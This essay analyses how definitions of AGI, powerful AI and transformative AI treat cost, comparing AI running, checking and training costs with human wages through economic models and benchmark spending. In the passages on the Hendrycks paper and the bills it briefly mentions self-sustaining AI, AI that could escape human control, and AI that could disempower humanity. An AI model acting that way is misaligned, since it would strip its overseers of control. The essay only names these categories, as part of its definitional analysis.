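*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency" of a well-educated adult. It divides cognition into ten abilities, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, each worth a tenth of the total score. A system reaches AGI at 100%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with GPT-5 getting zero for storing long-term memories.

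"A Definition of AGI" deliberately leaves economics out. It defines "human-level AI, not economy-level AI", and does not offer its AGI score as a predictor of automation. It argues that a narrow product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being generally intelligent. That is a good objection to a test based on profit alone, but it has less force against OpenAI's charter, because no phone outperforms people at most kinds of paid work.

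The same paper has a separate category, *Replacement AI*, that does include affordability. Replacement AI "performs almost all tasks more effectively and affordably", including physical tasks, so that human labor becomes economically obsolete. This is stricter than cost parity, since the AI has to be better and cheaper. AI Impacts' cheap hairdresser, whose haircuts are slightly worse, would not qualify.

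Hendrycks and colleagues also define several dangerous kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI. Their definitions of an AI that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can attack critical infrastructure have no cost clause, which makes sense for acts that need to happen only once. The definition of *Self-Sustaining AI* implies a cost limit, because the AI must operate indefinitely and acquire its own resources. A system that cost a million dollars an hour to run would have to acquire almost nine billion dollars a year.

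Price has no effect on the AGI score itself, but speed does. One of the ten abilities is doing simple tasks quickly, such as reading, typing or reacting to a signal. An expensive machine could therefore score 100% if its cost comes from running many chips at once, but might never do so if its cost comes from computing for a very long time.

Some costly workarounds don't earn full credit. Developers often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by giving it an enormous amount of text to hold in view. Hendrycks and colleagues call this inefficient and compute-intensive, and say it fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. They test long-term memory separately, so a system can't pass by spending more on the substitute. This partly answers the worry that a definition without a price limit would count brute force as intelligence.

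### Powerful AI and its millions of copies

According to Arena Magazine's *Life Liberty and Superintelligence*, Dario Amodei of Anthropic avoids the term AGI and prefers "powerful AI" because the usual terms carry "sci-fi baggage and hype". His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeats an earlier definition of the term to specify the level of AI that raises concerns for civilization. It describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and carries out tasks lasting days or weeks on its own. The system has no body, but it can control machines through a computer.

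None of that limits the price. But Amodei also requires that the computing resources used to train the model "can be repurposed to run millions of instances of ...", each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Fortune (2026) reported when the essay came out in January that he expects computing clusters that large by about 2027.

This requirement works as a cost condition, and a demanding one. If a cluster costs $R$ dollars an hour and runs $N$ copies at $s$ times human speed, an hour's worth of human work costs

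$$\frac{R}{N s}.$$

Suppose the cluster costs ten billion dollars a year, the same as AI Impacts' single machine, or about 1.14 million dollars an hour. If it runs a million copies at ten times human speed, the equivalent of an hour of human work costs about 11 cents. For that work to cost 100 dollars, the cluster would have to cost a billion dollars an hour, or nearly nine trillion a year. Any system that meets Amodei's definition on a cluster that somebody could build is therefore far cheaper than a professional, not counting the wages of people who check its output.

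A machine that costs a million dollars an hour to run is not powerful AI in Amodei's sense, even if it is intelligent enough, because a million copies would cost a trillion dollars an hour. Excluding it fits most of Amodei's worries, since a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that could overwhelm other nations or upset the economy would require many copies. It fits his worry about terrorists less well, since a single attack might need only a few hundred hours of the machine's help.

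### Laws and bills

Section 1535 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal 2026 requires the Secretary of Defense to set up a committee on the future of AI, whose work includes planning for advanced systems such as AGI. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, notes that the statute doesn't define AGI, and describes the common understanding as AI that could automate most jobs requiring human thought. Like OpenAI's "outperform", "could automate" leaves open whether the AI must cost no more than human workers. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, an entry in an archive of AI legislation, the act became law on December 18, 2025, and the committee must report to Congress by January 31, 2027. The committee will have to choose a definition of AGI, with or without a cost condition, before it can forecast when AGI will arrive.

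Two bills that do define superintelligence have not become law. Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill they proposed in September 2026, would ban a system if it meets either of two descriptions:

- It shows, or "can easily be modified to exhibit", abilities that match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks.
- It is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

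Neither description mentions cost. The first only requires a system to match people, so it is closer to most definitions of AGI than to the usual idea of superintelligence. It would also make the million-dollar machine illegal, and violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

Leaving out cost suits a safety law, but this wording needs to specify a level of spending, because a model can perform better when it computes for longer. Suppose a model matches people only when someone spends a million dollars an hour running it, and its developer has never spent that much. The developer could argue that the model does not exhibit the banned abilities, while a prosecutor could argue that spending more is an easy modification. Testing the model at a stated level of spending would settle the question before a case reached court.

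According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the 2025 Senate bill S. 2938 covers AI that can operate autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most cognitive domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. The summary mentions no cost limit. It lists a fine of at least a million dollars for each day that a developer breaks the bill's rules. If a system cost a million dollars an hour to run, the minimum daily fine would equal one hour's running cost and would hardly deter its developer.

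METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, also leaves out cost. It describes AGI in a short note as AI that matches or exceeds human-level capabilities on the vast majority of cognitive tasks.

| Definition | Does the million-dollar machine count? | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, results only | Yes, unless physical work is required | Its work is better than people's |
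| OpenAI's charter, value for money | No | Nearly all its work is worth far less than it costs |
| *Position* (AGI) | Yes | A demonstration is enough |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (AGI) | Yes, if it is also fast | Price does not affect the score |
| Hendrycks and colleagues (Replacement AI) | No | It must be more affordable than people |
| Amodei (powerful AI) | No | Nobody could run millions of copies |
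| Sanders and Casar (superintelligence) | Yes | Matching people is enough |

### The objection to economic value

Some critics think economic value has no place in a definition of intelligence. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) starts from the philosophical idea of a *thick concept*, which both describes and judges. Intelligence is a thick concept because calling behavior intelligent also expresses approval of it. Anyone who defines the term must decide which behavior deserves that approval, and the decision depends on values. When OpenAI measures AGI by economically valuable work, it assumes that other work is worth less.

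They object to writers presenting value choices as technical ones, but not to the values themselves, since they think no definition can avoid them. OpenAI does fairly well by that standard because it is open about the values in its definition.

Their objection also applies to cost conditions, which use pay to measure what work is worth. Someone who looks after an elderly parent at home earns nothing, and no AI can undercut a wage of zero. A definition that required cost parity would therefore either leave this work out or price it at what a hired carer charges, and either choice is a judgment about how much unpaid care matters.

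In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe a "Goal Lottery", in which incentives or luck lead a field to adopt goals that it cannot justify on scientific, engineering or social grounds, and give OpenAI's definition as an example. They doubt that an emphasis on profit will produce the most useful products or any real agreement about goals, especially for minority groups.

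The usual defense of economic definitions is that their tests are observable. Hiring, wages and prices leave records, while nobody can look up how intelligent a system is. In 2005, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson proposed an "employment test" that would track the fraction of human jobs that machines can do acceptably. Morris and colleagues, who also want to count artistic and social value, grant that economic value is a possible measure. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that a definition nobody can measure is hardly a definition. But it also objects that definitions based on performance offer no obvious measure except an ever-growing list of tests, and it favors measuring how quickly a system adapts to new tasks.

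The defense also depends on which reading of OpenAI's charter is right. Although laws and habits also affect hiring, employment records can show whether AI offers better value for money than people, but not whether its results are better. The million-dollar machine could outperform every lawyer in the country without replacing any of them. To detect this, evaluators would have to compare its work with people's, just as they would under a definition that never mentions economics. Anyone who recommends OpenAI's definition because hiring data can confirm when it is met is therefore adding a cost condition, perhaps without noticing.

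Definitions that leave cost out still involve value judgments. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart review criticisms of human intelligence tests, including that they are racist, are biased against disabled people, and define intelligence as whatever they measure. These criticisms also apply to the later definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, which is built on that kind of test. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their examples are specific to English and that other ways of weighting the ten abilities would be reasonable.

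Blili-Hamelin and colleagues would rather give up AGI as a goal than improve its definition, because they think the word feeds hype. Someone who has to define it for a contract or a law can't do that, but can follow another of their recommendations and state goals in highly specific language. For example, a ministry that sets a trigger at cost parity with human labor could call it a labor threshold instead of AGI. The choice of threshold would still be a value judgment, but readers would be less likely to mistake it for a finding about intelligence.

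## Setting the human side of the comparison

A ministry that ties a labor threshold to cost parity still has to specify the human cost and whether that means the wage or everything the employer spends.

A definition meant to predict whether employers will replace workers with AI should use the full cost of employment rather than the wage. Suppose a bookkeeper earns 20 dollars an hour. Her employer also pays for payroll taxes, insurance, holidays, a desk and management, which brings the total to 30 dollars for each hour she works. An AI that keeps the books for 25 dollars an hour costs more than her wage, but switching to it saves the employer five dollars an hour.

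When professionals bill clients, the cost of human labor also depends on who is paying for it. A law firm might charge 150 dollars an hour for a lawyer it pays 70. A client would compare the AI's price with 150 dollars, while the firm would compare the cost of running the AI with 70 dollars plus any overhead it would save by not employing the lawyer. Both comparisons are fair. Comparing the AI's running cost with the client's bill is not, because the bill includes the firm's profit.

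### Three wordings

Davidson defines AGI as one or more programs that can perform virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, "for no more money than it would cost for a human to do it". The definition sets no dollar figure and compares costs task by task. According to a footnote, it covers both a single agent and a collection of narrower systems working together. This makes parity easier to reach, since a cheap specialized program can do the bookkeeping and an expensive general one is needed only for the other tasks.

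"A human" could refer to different people with different prices. "As well as any human" seems to set quality at the level of the best. Suppose the country's best tax lawyer charges 2,000 dollars an hour and an ordinary one charges 150. An AI that equals the best for 500 dollars an hour costs a quarter as much as the best lawyer but more than three times as much as the ordinary one. The price and the quality should come from the same person, so the better comparison is with the 2,000-dollar rate. A new definition could easily specify this.

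In September 2022, the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that would change its views on AI. Nick Beckstead, who announced the prizes, gave a specific figure for the cost of AI labor. He asked readers to imagine that for any human who can do any job, some program could do the same job "for $25/hr or less". In his scenario, whole companies would consist of AI workers under AI managers. FTX filed for bankruptcy before the prize deadline, and the fund almost certainly never paid.

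The figure of 25 dollars an hour only illustrates the definition. Beckstead would count AGI as developed once AI systems powered a "comparably profound transformation" to the one that such a world would bring, "in economic terms or otherwise". AI could qualify without replacing every job; he gives emotional support as an example of work it might not do. He thought that Karnofsky's PASTA, AI that automates science and technology, would probably qualify too. Human extinction would count automatically, regardless of economic statistics. Under this test, a system that cost 40 dollars an hour and remade the economy would be AGI, so citing the Future Fund for a 25-dollar limit misstates its definition, which is based on effects rather than price.

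Open Philanthropy (2023) ran the successor to that contest and dropped the dollar figure. It defined AGI as AI that performs "nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks" at "roughly human cost or less". The word "roughly" leaves it unclear whether an AI that costs 1.5 times as much as a person qualifies. That did little harm in an essay contest whose judges gave a third of the marks for clarifying concepts, but it would lead to disputes in a contract. "Strategically valuable" also includes work that has no market wage, such as planning a military campaign. Governments pay people for this work on official pay scales, which may bear little relation to what the work is worth to them.

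To see how far these wordings differ, suppose a lawyer costs $150 an hour, a cashier $15 and a call-center worker $12, and an AI does all three jobs equally well at a single price per hour of human work it replaces.

| Comparison | AI at $40 an hour | AI at $20 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyer at $150 | Saves $110 | Saves $130 |
| Cashier at $15 | Loses $25 | Loses $5 |
| Call-center worker at $12 | Loses $28 | Loses $8 |
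| Flat cap of $25 | Fails in every job | Passes in every job |
| Davidson's wording | Fails | Fails |
| Open Philanthropy's wording | Fails | Depends on "roughly" |

At 40 dollars, the AI exceeds the 25-dollar cap even in the law firm, where it would save more than two thirds of the bill. At 20 dollars, it meets the cap everywhere, but the shop and the call center have no reason to buy it. A flat cap is stricter than parity for workers who cost more than 25 dollars and looser for those who cost less. Its advantage is that a judge who knows the AI's price can apply it without surveying wages.

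Whether AI meets Davidson's definition depends on the wages of the lowest-paid workers, because "virtually any" cognitive task includes call center work. If a call center moves to a country where that work costs three dollars an hour, AI has to do an hour's worth of it for less than three dollars. A definition that doesn't name a labor market therefore sets a much lower price limit than most readers would guess.

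### Most jobs or most wages

Karnofsky's jobs description of transformative AI counts either most of the world's full-time jobs or more than half of its wages, at about the cost of employing people. Write $w_i$ for what worker $i$ costs per hour, $n$ for the number of workers and $c$ for the AI's price for the same work. If we ignore the slack in "about", the jobs measure requires

$$\frac{\text{number of workers with } w_i \ge c}{n} > \frac{1}{2},$$

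and the wages measure requires

$$\frac{\sum_{w_i \ge c} w_i}{\sum_i w_i} > \frac{1}{2}.$$

These measures can give different answers because pay is so unequal. Solidarity Center's *650 Million Workers Earn Less than 1% of World Income* reports International Labour Organization (ILO) data showing that the best-paid tenth of the world's workers receive 48.9% of all pay and the lowest-paid half receive 6.4%. An AI that matched the cost of the top tenth alone would be 1.1 percentage points short of the 50% threshold for wages. It could meet that threshold by matching the cost of about 11% of workers, most of them in rich countries.

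The two measures also imply very different prices. UN News' *Pay packet inequality growing worldwide, says new UN report* puts the top group, about 300 million people, at around $7,500 a month, and almost half of all workers at $200. At 170 hours a month, that is about $44 and $1.20 an hour. The 40% of workers in between share the remaining 44.7% of pay, or about $10 an hour on average. The median worker is the lowest paid of this middle group, so earns less than that. An AI at $30 an hour might well meet the wages measure, while the jobs measure would require a price below $10 and perhaps far below.

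These rough figures date from 2019 and count workers rather than full-time jobs, so some of the low monthly pay reflects short hours. The gap is wide enough that it would remain after correcting for these problems.

Someone who cares about growth should probably measure wages, because they are closer than headcounts to the value of what people produce. A government worried about unemployment should count the workers in its own country. The two measures can differ more in some regions than in others. DevelopmentAid's *Just 10 percent of workers receive nearly half of global pay* (2019) reports that the lower-paid half of workers receives 22.9% of labor income in the European Union but 3.3% in Sub-Saharan Africa.

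### Wages that respond to AI

The comparison so far has held wages fixed while the AI's price varied. In practice, the pay for a job changes once an AI competes for it.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out where pay ends up in his model of an AGI economy. Let $\alpha$ be the computing needed to replicate a worker's output and $A$ the value of what one unit of computing produces elsewhere in the economy. Using AI for that worker's job then costs $A\alpha$. Once AI does all the work that growth depends on, a worker in a job that AI also does is worth only the computing he or she saves, so the wage settles at

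$$W = A\alpha.$$

People with several skills take whichever job saves the most computing. Wages stay above zero because the chips that would replace a worker always have another use.

If wages fall to the cost of AI that can do the same work, human and AI labor cost the same. If the comparison uses wages at that point, the AI would just meet a definition that requires it to cost "no more than" a human, but not one that requires it to work "more cheaply", as in the AI Impacts surveys. Cheaper computing would not change this, because wages would fall with it.

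How wages come to equal the AI's cost depends on whether chips are scarce. Suppose a translator earns 60 dollars an hour and an AI suddenly becomes able to do the work for 20. If chips are plentiful, the translator's pay in Restrepo's model drops at once to 20 dollars. The AI then costs a third as much as a human at last month's pay but the same as a human at this month's pay, even though the AI has not changed. If chips are scarce, firms wait until the wage equals the AI's cost before they automate a worker's last remaining task, and pay changes without a jump.

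Restrepo separates *bottleneck* work, which has to expand if the economy is to keep growing, from *supplementary* work, which can stay at a fixed amount without becoming extremely valuable. AI eventually does all bottleneck work, but people may keep some supplementary work because so many of them are available that their wages are too low to justify using chips instead. His possible examples include design, customer support, judicial work and the arts. An AI could therefore do all the essential work and still fail Davidson's definition at current wages, because customer support staff without better options were working for less than the AI costs.

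In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) propose a looser definition that would avoid this. AGI would be achieved when AI can do some set of tasks that is enough, on its own, for output to grow without limit. This definition is hard to apply because, as Restrepo notes, what counts as essential will depend on future preferences and on which alternatives exist.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that wages can fall to the AI's level even while some tasks remain beyond it. They rank tasks by how much computing a machine needs for them, and machines take over from the easiest upward. A unit of machinery does as much of an automated task as a unit of labor, so the cost comparison is simply the machine's rent against the wage. At first labor is scarce and the wage is higher. Workers who lose tasks crowd into the ones that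 are left. With $K$ units of machinery and $L$ of labor, the wage has fallen to the rent by the time the automated share of tasks reaches

$$\frac{K/L}{1 + K/L}.$$

In one of their illustrations, there is ten times as much machinery as labor. Wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85%, and they equal the machines' rent once machines can do about 91%. The rent rises steeply over the same stretch. Measured at current prices, the machines' cost advantage over people would therefore shrink and then vanish as they took over more tasks.

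Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, argues that comparative advantage does not guarantee that human wages will hold up, contrary to a common objection. He accepts that people and machines would still gain from trading with each other, but the theory doesn't determine how much each side gains. Horses still have comparative advantages over people, but the combustion engine destroyed most of their economic value.

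Restrepo appears more optimistic about wages than Korinek and Suh. He argues that if computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, total wages in an AGI economy must be at least as high as before, since any representative group of workers could withdraw and produce the way they used to. However, he is comparing AGI with an economy that has no computing. In Korinek and Suh's model too, with the stock of machinery held fixed, the wage after full automation equals the wage before any automation, and the collapse is a fall from the peak in between. Thompson and colleagues similarly object that moving from today's partial automation to full automation might not benefit workers. If today's economy is near such a peak, today's wages are an unusually high baseline, which makes cost parity easier for AI to reach.

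Whether wages will rise or fall is also hard to predict. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios. In one, wages rise indefinitely because some tasks always remain too hard to automate. In two others, full automation takes 20 years or five, and wages collapse. Korinek dates the collapse in the five-year case to the third year. In the last, a burst of automation lowers wages, which recover once enough capital has built up to make labor scarce again. In that scenario, an AI whose price never changed could pass a current-wage test, fail it and then pass again.

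### Fixing a base year

A definition can avoid this by comparing the AI's cost with what people cost in a named year, adjusted only for inflation. If the baseline is the translator's 60 dollars, the AI at 20 dollars meets the condition both before and after the translator's pay falls. The year should predate any large effect of AI on wages, or the baseline will include part of the effect it is supposed to exclude.

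Karnofsky's wording fixes the list of tasks in 2016 but gives no date for the cost, referring only to what it "would cost to employ humans". Beckstead's 25 dollars has no year attached either, although his contest asked about AGI by 2043 and by 2100. With 3% inflation, 25 dollars in January 2043 would buy about what 14 dollars bought in 2022, and by 2100 it would buy what 2.50 dollars did. A reader who left the figure unadjusted would be forecasting a far cheaper machine, in real terms, for 2100 than for 2043.

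A fixed baseline gradually stops reflecting the choice employers face. In Korinek and Suh's scenario without AGI, wages grow roughly in line with output, at about 2% a year, which would raise the translator's 60 dollars to about 89 in 20 years. An AI that cost 75 dollars would then fail the test even though every translation agency could save money by using it. If wages instead fell to 15 dollars, an AI that cost 20 would pass even though agencies would keep their human translators.

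Adjusting for inflation is also difficult because the result depends on the price index. Korinek points out that only relative prices matter, and that AGI could make computers, robots and human labor cheaper relative to housing, energy and food. An index that gives housing a lot of weight would then show higher inflation than one dominated by software and services, so the AI could cost more and still meet the condition. The definition should therefore specify which index it uses.

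The list of tasks also goes out of date. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a summary of his research for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek writes of AI advancing toward all human cognitive work, "including new tasks that don't even exist yet". A list from 2024 can't include those tasks. This is less of a worry if, as Korinek and Suh see it, new jobs are recombinations of old mental operations. A prompt engineer, for example, defines a goal, writes something, reads the reply and judges it, all of which people did before there were chatbots. A list of such basic operations would stay current for longer than a list of jobs. But employers don't pay by the operation, so somebody would have to estimate each one's price from the pay of the jobs that use it.

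The choice again depends on the purpose. A forecaster who wants to know when AI will be able to do today's work at today's human cost should use wages from a fixed year, because otherwise the forecast also depends on how wages change. A ministry deciding when to pay for retraining wants to know what employers will do next month, so it should use current pay in its own country. It should start paying at parity rather than wait for AI to become cheaper than people, which might never happen in Restrepo's model.

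### Work that has no human price

If an AI can do a task that no human can, such as reading all of last year's scientific papers within a few days, there is no human cost to compare with its own. Davidson's definition handles this well enough because it only requires the AI to match people, and an AI that does what no human can has exceeded that standard. Beckstead's picture covers only jobs that some human can do. Open Philanthropy's wording is a problem because its category of nearly all valuable tasks might include many that no human can do, especially strategic ones such as tracking every ship at sea at once.

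It is better to leave such tasks out of the parity test and judge them by whether the AI can do them within a stated budget. Pricing them by the human labor they would take if time were no object can make almost any price look reasonable. Three million papers at an hour each and 50 dollars an hour come to 150 million dollars, so an AI that did the work for 100 million would pass, though nobody would have paid either amount. The wage models don't help, because every task in them is one that people can do.

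Other work has no AI cost to compare with the cost of human labor because customers want a person. Korinek's examples include therapists, childcare workers, athletes and clergy, and he adds judges and company officers, whom the law requires to be human. He expects much of this demand to weaken over time. Restrepo thinks enough computing could make up for the missing human touch, for instance by providing a superhuman therapist who is always available. The work would then have an AI price, though perhaps an impractically high one. Thompson and colleagues find that hard to imagine for sport, where the human struggle is much of what people pay to see. I agree with them about sport, but Restrepo may well be right about therapy.

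The qualifiers "virtually any" and "nearly all" let an AI meet a definition without doing the jobs that society reserves for people, but only if there are few such jobs, and there might be many. Korinek and Suh call these jobs "nostalgic", and in their model a large enough volume of them keeps wages growing even when machines could do everything. A definition that exempts such work should therefore list the exempt occupations and their share of employment in the base year. Otherwise a developer could excuse its system from any job it does badly by claiming that customers prefer a person.

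## Setting the AI side of the comparison

A definition that specifies what a person costs must also specify what counts as the AI's cost. Developers usually charge for the amount of text a model reads and writes, but an employer who wants usable work also pays for the software and databases the AI uses, failed attempts, people to check the output, and fitting the AI into the workplace. Training the model is a further cost, which may fall on someone other than the employer.

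The cost per accepted result puts all of these together:

$$\frac{\text{run cost} + \text{checking cost}}{\text{success rate}} + \frac{\text{fixed cost}}{\text{number of results}}.$$

The run cost is the price of one attempt, including tools. The checking cost is the pay of whoever decides whether that attempt is good enough, and the success rate is the share of attempts that pass. At a success rate of 50%, one usable result takes two attempts on average, and the employer pays to run and check both. Fixed costs stay the same however much work the AI does.

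Suppose a task takes a person one hour and costs the employer $60. An AI attempts it for $4, a person paid the same hourly rate checks each attempt in ten minutes for $10, and half the attempts pass. Ignoring fixed costs, each accepted result costs (4 + 10) / 0.5 = $28, so the AI meets a definition that requires cost parity with human labor. If the check takes half an hour and costs $30, each accepted result costs (4 + 30) / 0.5 = $68, and the AI does not meet the definition. Comparing only the $4 with the $60 would put the AI's cost at a fifteenth of the person's in both cases.

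Cheaper chips would barely help in the second case. Even if the AI ran for free, each result would cost $60, exactly what the person costs. Write $w$ for the person's hourly cost, $h$ for the fraction of an hour that a check takes, $p$ for the success rate and $r$ for the run cost. If the checker costs as much as the worker, the AI reaches parity when

$$r \le w(p - h).$$

With a ten-minute check, the employer in the example could pay up to $20 per attempt. If checking takes a larger share of the hour than the AI's success rate, even a free AI would not be worth using. Catalini and colleagues' separate curves for automation and checking suggest the same conclusion, but the inequality gives the exact limit.

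The formula assumes that the AI will eventually succeed if the employer keeps trying, but often it won't. An employer can instead give each failed task to a person. Each task then costs $r + hw + (1 - p)w$ on average, which is $44 with the short check and $64 with the long one. This is no more than $w$ under the same condition as before, so giving failed tasks to a person changes the size of the saving but not whether the AI passes.

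Checkers also miss mistakes. If one accepted result in 20 is wrong and costs $500 to fix, that adds an average of $25 to each, and the $28 result costs $53. If one in ten is wrong, it costs $78 and the AI fails. People make mistakes too, so a fair comparison applies the same formula to their work. Counting review for the AI but only pay for the person makes the AI look worse than it is. If a manager spends $6 checking each hour of the person's work and sends back a tenth of it to be redone, an accepted result from the person costs (60 + 6) / 0.9, or about $73. The AI with the half-hour check now passes at $68.

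### Adaptation and training

Suppose a company spends $50,000 connecting the AI to its files and teaching its staff to use it. If the company needs 500 results, this setup adds $100 to each, raising the cost per result from $28 to $128. If it needs 10,000, the setup adds $5 to each. The AI reaches parity at about 1,560 results, so it can meet the parity condition in a large company and fail it in a small one that does the same work.

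Training is a fixed cost that the developer can spread over all its sales. If the price already covers some of that cost, adding a share of training to the price counts it twice. A developer can also charge less than the model costs to run to win customers, which makes the AI look cheaper than it is. An employer choosing between the AI and a person this year should use the price. Someone judging whether the technology itself has reached parity should use the developer's running cost, because the developer may stop subsidizing the price.

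Once a developer has paid to train a model, it gains by selling the model's work at any price above the running cost. Training costs therefore mainly affect whether anyone builds the model, and have less effect on whether employers use it. That is a good reason to leave them out of a definition about replacing workers, provided that somebody can pay for the training.

### What a spending limit does to a result

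Failed attempts can account for most of an AI's cost. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI models on 68 conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. The models had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check a proof. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours per attempt. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

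The two successful attempts cost $218 and $247, but the whole run cost about $20,000 because nearly all of the other 66 attempts used up their budget. Each solution therefore cost about $10,000, compared with about $230 if only the successful attempts are counted.

Lean makes checking almost free but raises the cost of running the AI. When an OpenAI model settled a different Erdős problem, its written proof took 18 pages, and a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines of code, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had yet written in Lean. The AI would have had far less work to do if a mathematician had checked the 18 pages instead. The $300 limit therefore covers both finding a proof and translating it into Lean. If the definition accepted written proofs, running the AI would cost less and checking would cost more.

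The result also depended on which price list the testers used. OpenAI hadn't published Astra's prices at the time, so the testing software calculated its costs at the rates of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's real prices were about twice as high, and attempts that stopped at a nominal $300 had cost $545 to $572. Adamczewski and Bloom recalculated every attempt and dropped a third solution because it had cost $405, although its proof was still correct. They acknowledge that the correction is imperfect, since Astra could see its remaining budget and had paced its work by the wrong figure.

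They also tried the same conjectures again with larger budgets and different setups, and Astra solved five of the 68 at least once. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a post by the research group behind the test, all the attempts together used over $220,000 of computing. That is about $44,000 for each conjecture solved. The costs that they published for each solution show how many of the five would survive a given limit:

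| Limit per attempt | Conjectures with at least one solution within it |
|---|---|
| $50 | 1 |
| $200 | 2 |
| $300 | 2 |
| $500 | 4 |
| $700 | 5 |

The table shows that raising the budget from $300 to $600 could double the score, while raising it from $200 to $300 would add nothing. The attempts differed in budget and setup, so the table can't show what Astra would have done if it had known about each limit. One solution took 84 hours, so it would have failed the 72-hour rule even with an unlimited budget.

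Success rates varied widely between conjectures. Astra solved one in all six attempts and another in all four, but 172 attempts at 56 of the unsolved ones produced nothing. The 3% success rate is an average over the whole set, so a buyer can't expect to get a solution to a conjecture of their choice by spending $10,000. The same caution applies to any success rate averaged over easy and impossible tasks.

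A clause such as "does the task for no more than $300" could limit either the cost of each attempt or the average cost per solution, including failures. Astra met the first limit on two conjectures but exceeded the second by a factor of more than 30. The clause should specify which limit applies, how many attempts are allowed, and where the prices come from.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists every solution, including those found without AI. By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, many of them in a single OpenAI release of over 700 proofs that month. The page counts solutions no matter how much was spent to find them, so it comes closer to an any-cost test, though some of the increase may come from newer models or from people.

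Cost parity is hard to judge here because no mathematician had solved these conjectures for a known price. Ten thousand dollars would pay for about 167 hours of work at $60 an hour, and one of the five had been open since 1931, so Astra was almost certainly cheaper than people on the conjectures it solved. It did not solve the other 63, so they have no cost per result.

### Affordable to train and affordable to run

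Early forecasts of human-level AI considered only the price of the computer that would run it. Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, described them in a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's podcast about AI risk. Forecasters such as Ray Kurzweil expected AGI around the time a computer as powerful as the human brain cost $1,000 or $10,000, which put it between 2010 and 2030. Cotra thought they had underestimated how hard it would be to find the right program to run.

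*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates the computation needed to run a transformative model separately from the computation needed to train it. Cotra calls a model transformative if many copies of it running at once would amount to transformative AI. According to Epoch AI's summary, the report forecasts when an AI project could first afford the training.

Cotra bases this test of affordability on national output, not wages. She assumes that spending on one training run could eventually rise to 1% of the largest country's annual output, which would be 300 billion dollars in an economy of 30 trillion. She included parity with workers in an example she gave Filan, a "virtual human" who could do what a remote worker does "about as well and about as cheaply and quickly". She considered training such a model enough for a transformation, though perhaps more than necessary.

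Her training formula helps to explain why she could give running costs so little attention. It is

$$\text{training computation} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the number of operations the model performs per *subjective second*, the time the model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. $H$ is the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. Training requires $K P^{\alpha}$ periods of $H$ subjective seconds, a number that grows with $P$, the number of adjustable values in the model.

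Cotra's central estimate of $F$ is about $10^{16}$, ten times her estimate for the human brain. Under the approach she weights most heavily, her central estimates of training computation range from $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$ operations, depending on $H$. Dividing the lowest of these by $F$ gives $10^{15}$ subjective seconds, or about 32 million years, so the computation used to train the model could run about 32 million copies for a year at human speed. On those figures, anyone who could afford to train the model could also afford a workforce of millions, and training would be the main obstacle.

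This argument fails if developers reach human level in the way Ord describes, by letting a smaller model compute for much longer on each request. Suppose training takes only $10^{28}$ operations but the model needs $10^{18}$ per subjective second. The amount of computation used for training would then be enough to run only about 320 copies for a year. Such a model would be affordable to train by Cotra's test long before it could replace many workers. A definition that uses training costs as a stand-in for all costs should therefore also limit running costs.

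### Profit, research teams and shares of computing

Davidson's 2021 definition, which limits AI to what a human would cost, doesn't specify whether adaptation counts. His 2023 report on how fast AI could take off does include it. The report counts the tasks that AI can "readily" perform, meaning that an organization could profitably have AI do them after less than a year of engineering and reorganizing its work. Profit depends on every item in the formula, and it also reflects any improvement over a person's work, as the value-for-money reading of OpenAI's charter does. The test still differs from adoption because the reorganizing doesn't have to have happened yet.

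The drawback is that profit depends on the size of the organization. The $50,000 adaptation in the earlier example pays off for the company that needs 10,000 results and loses money for the one that needs 500. Davidson's wording doesn't specify how many organizations must be able to profit before a task counts. A definition that borrows it could require AI to be profitable for organizations that together employ at least half the people who do the task.

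Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets out the capabilities that require the company to take extra precautions. The April 2026 version includes a threshold for AI that can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers improving AI, "with approximately comparable all-inclusive costs". Because of the words "any team", an AI that could replace every team but one would not meet the threshold. Like Open Philanthropy's "roughly", "approximately" leaves unclear how close the costs must be.

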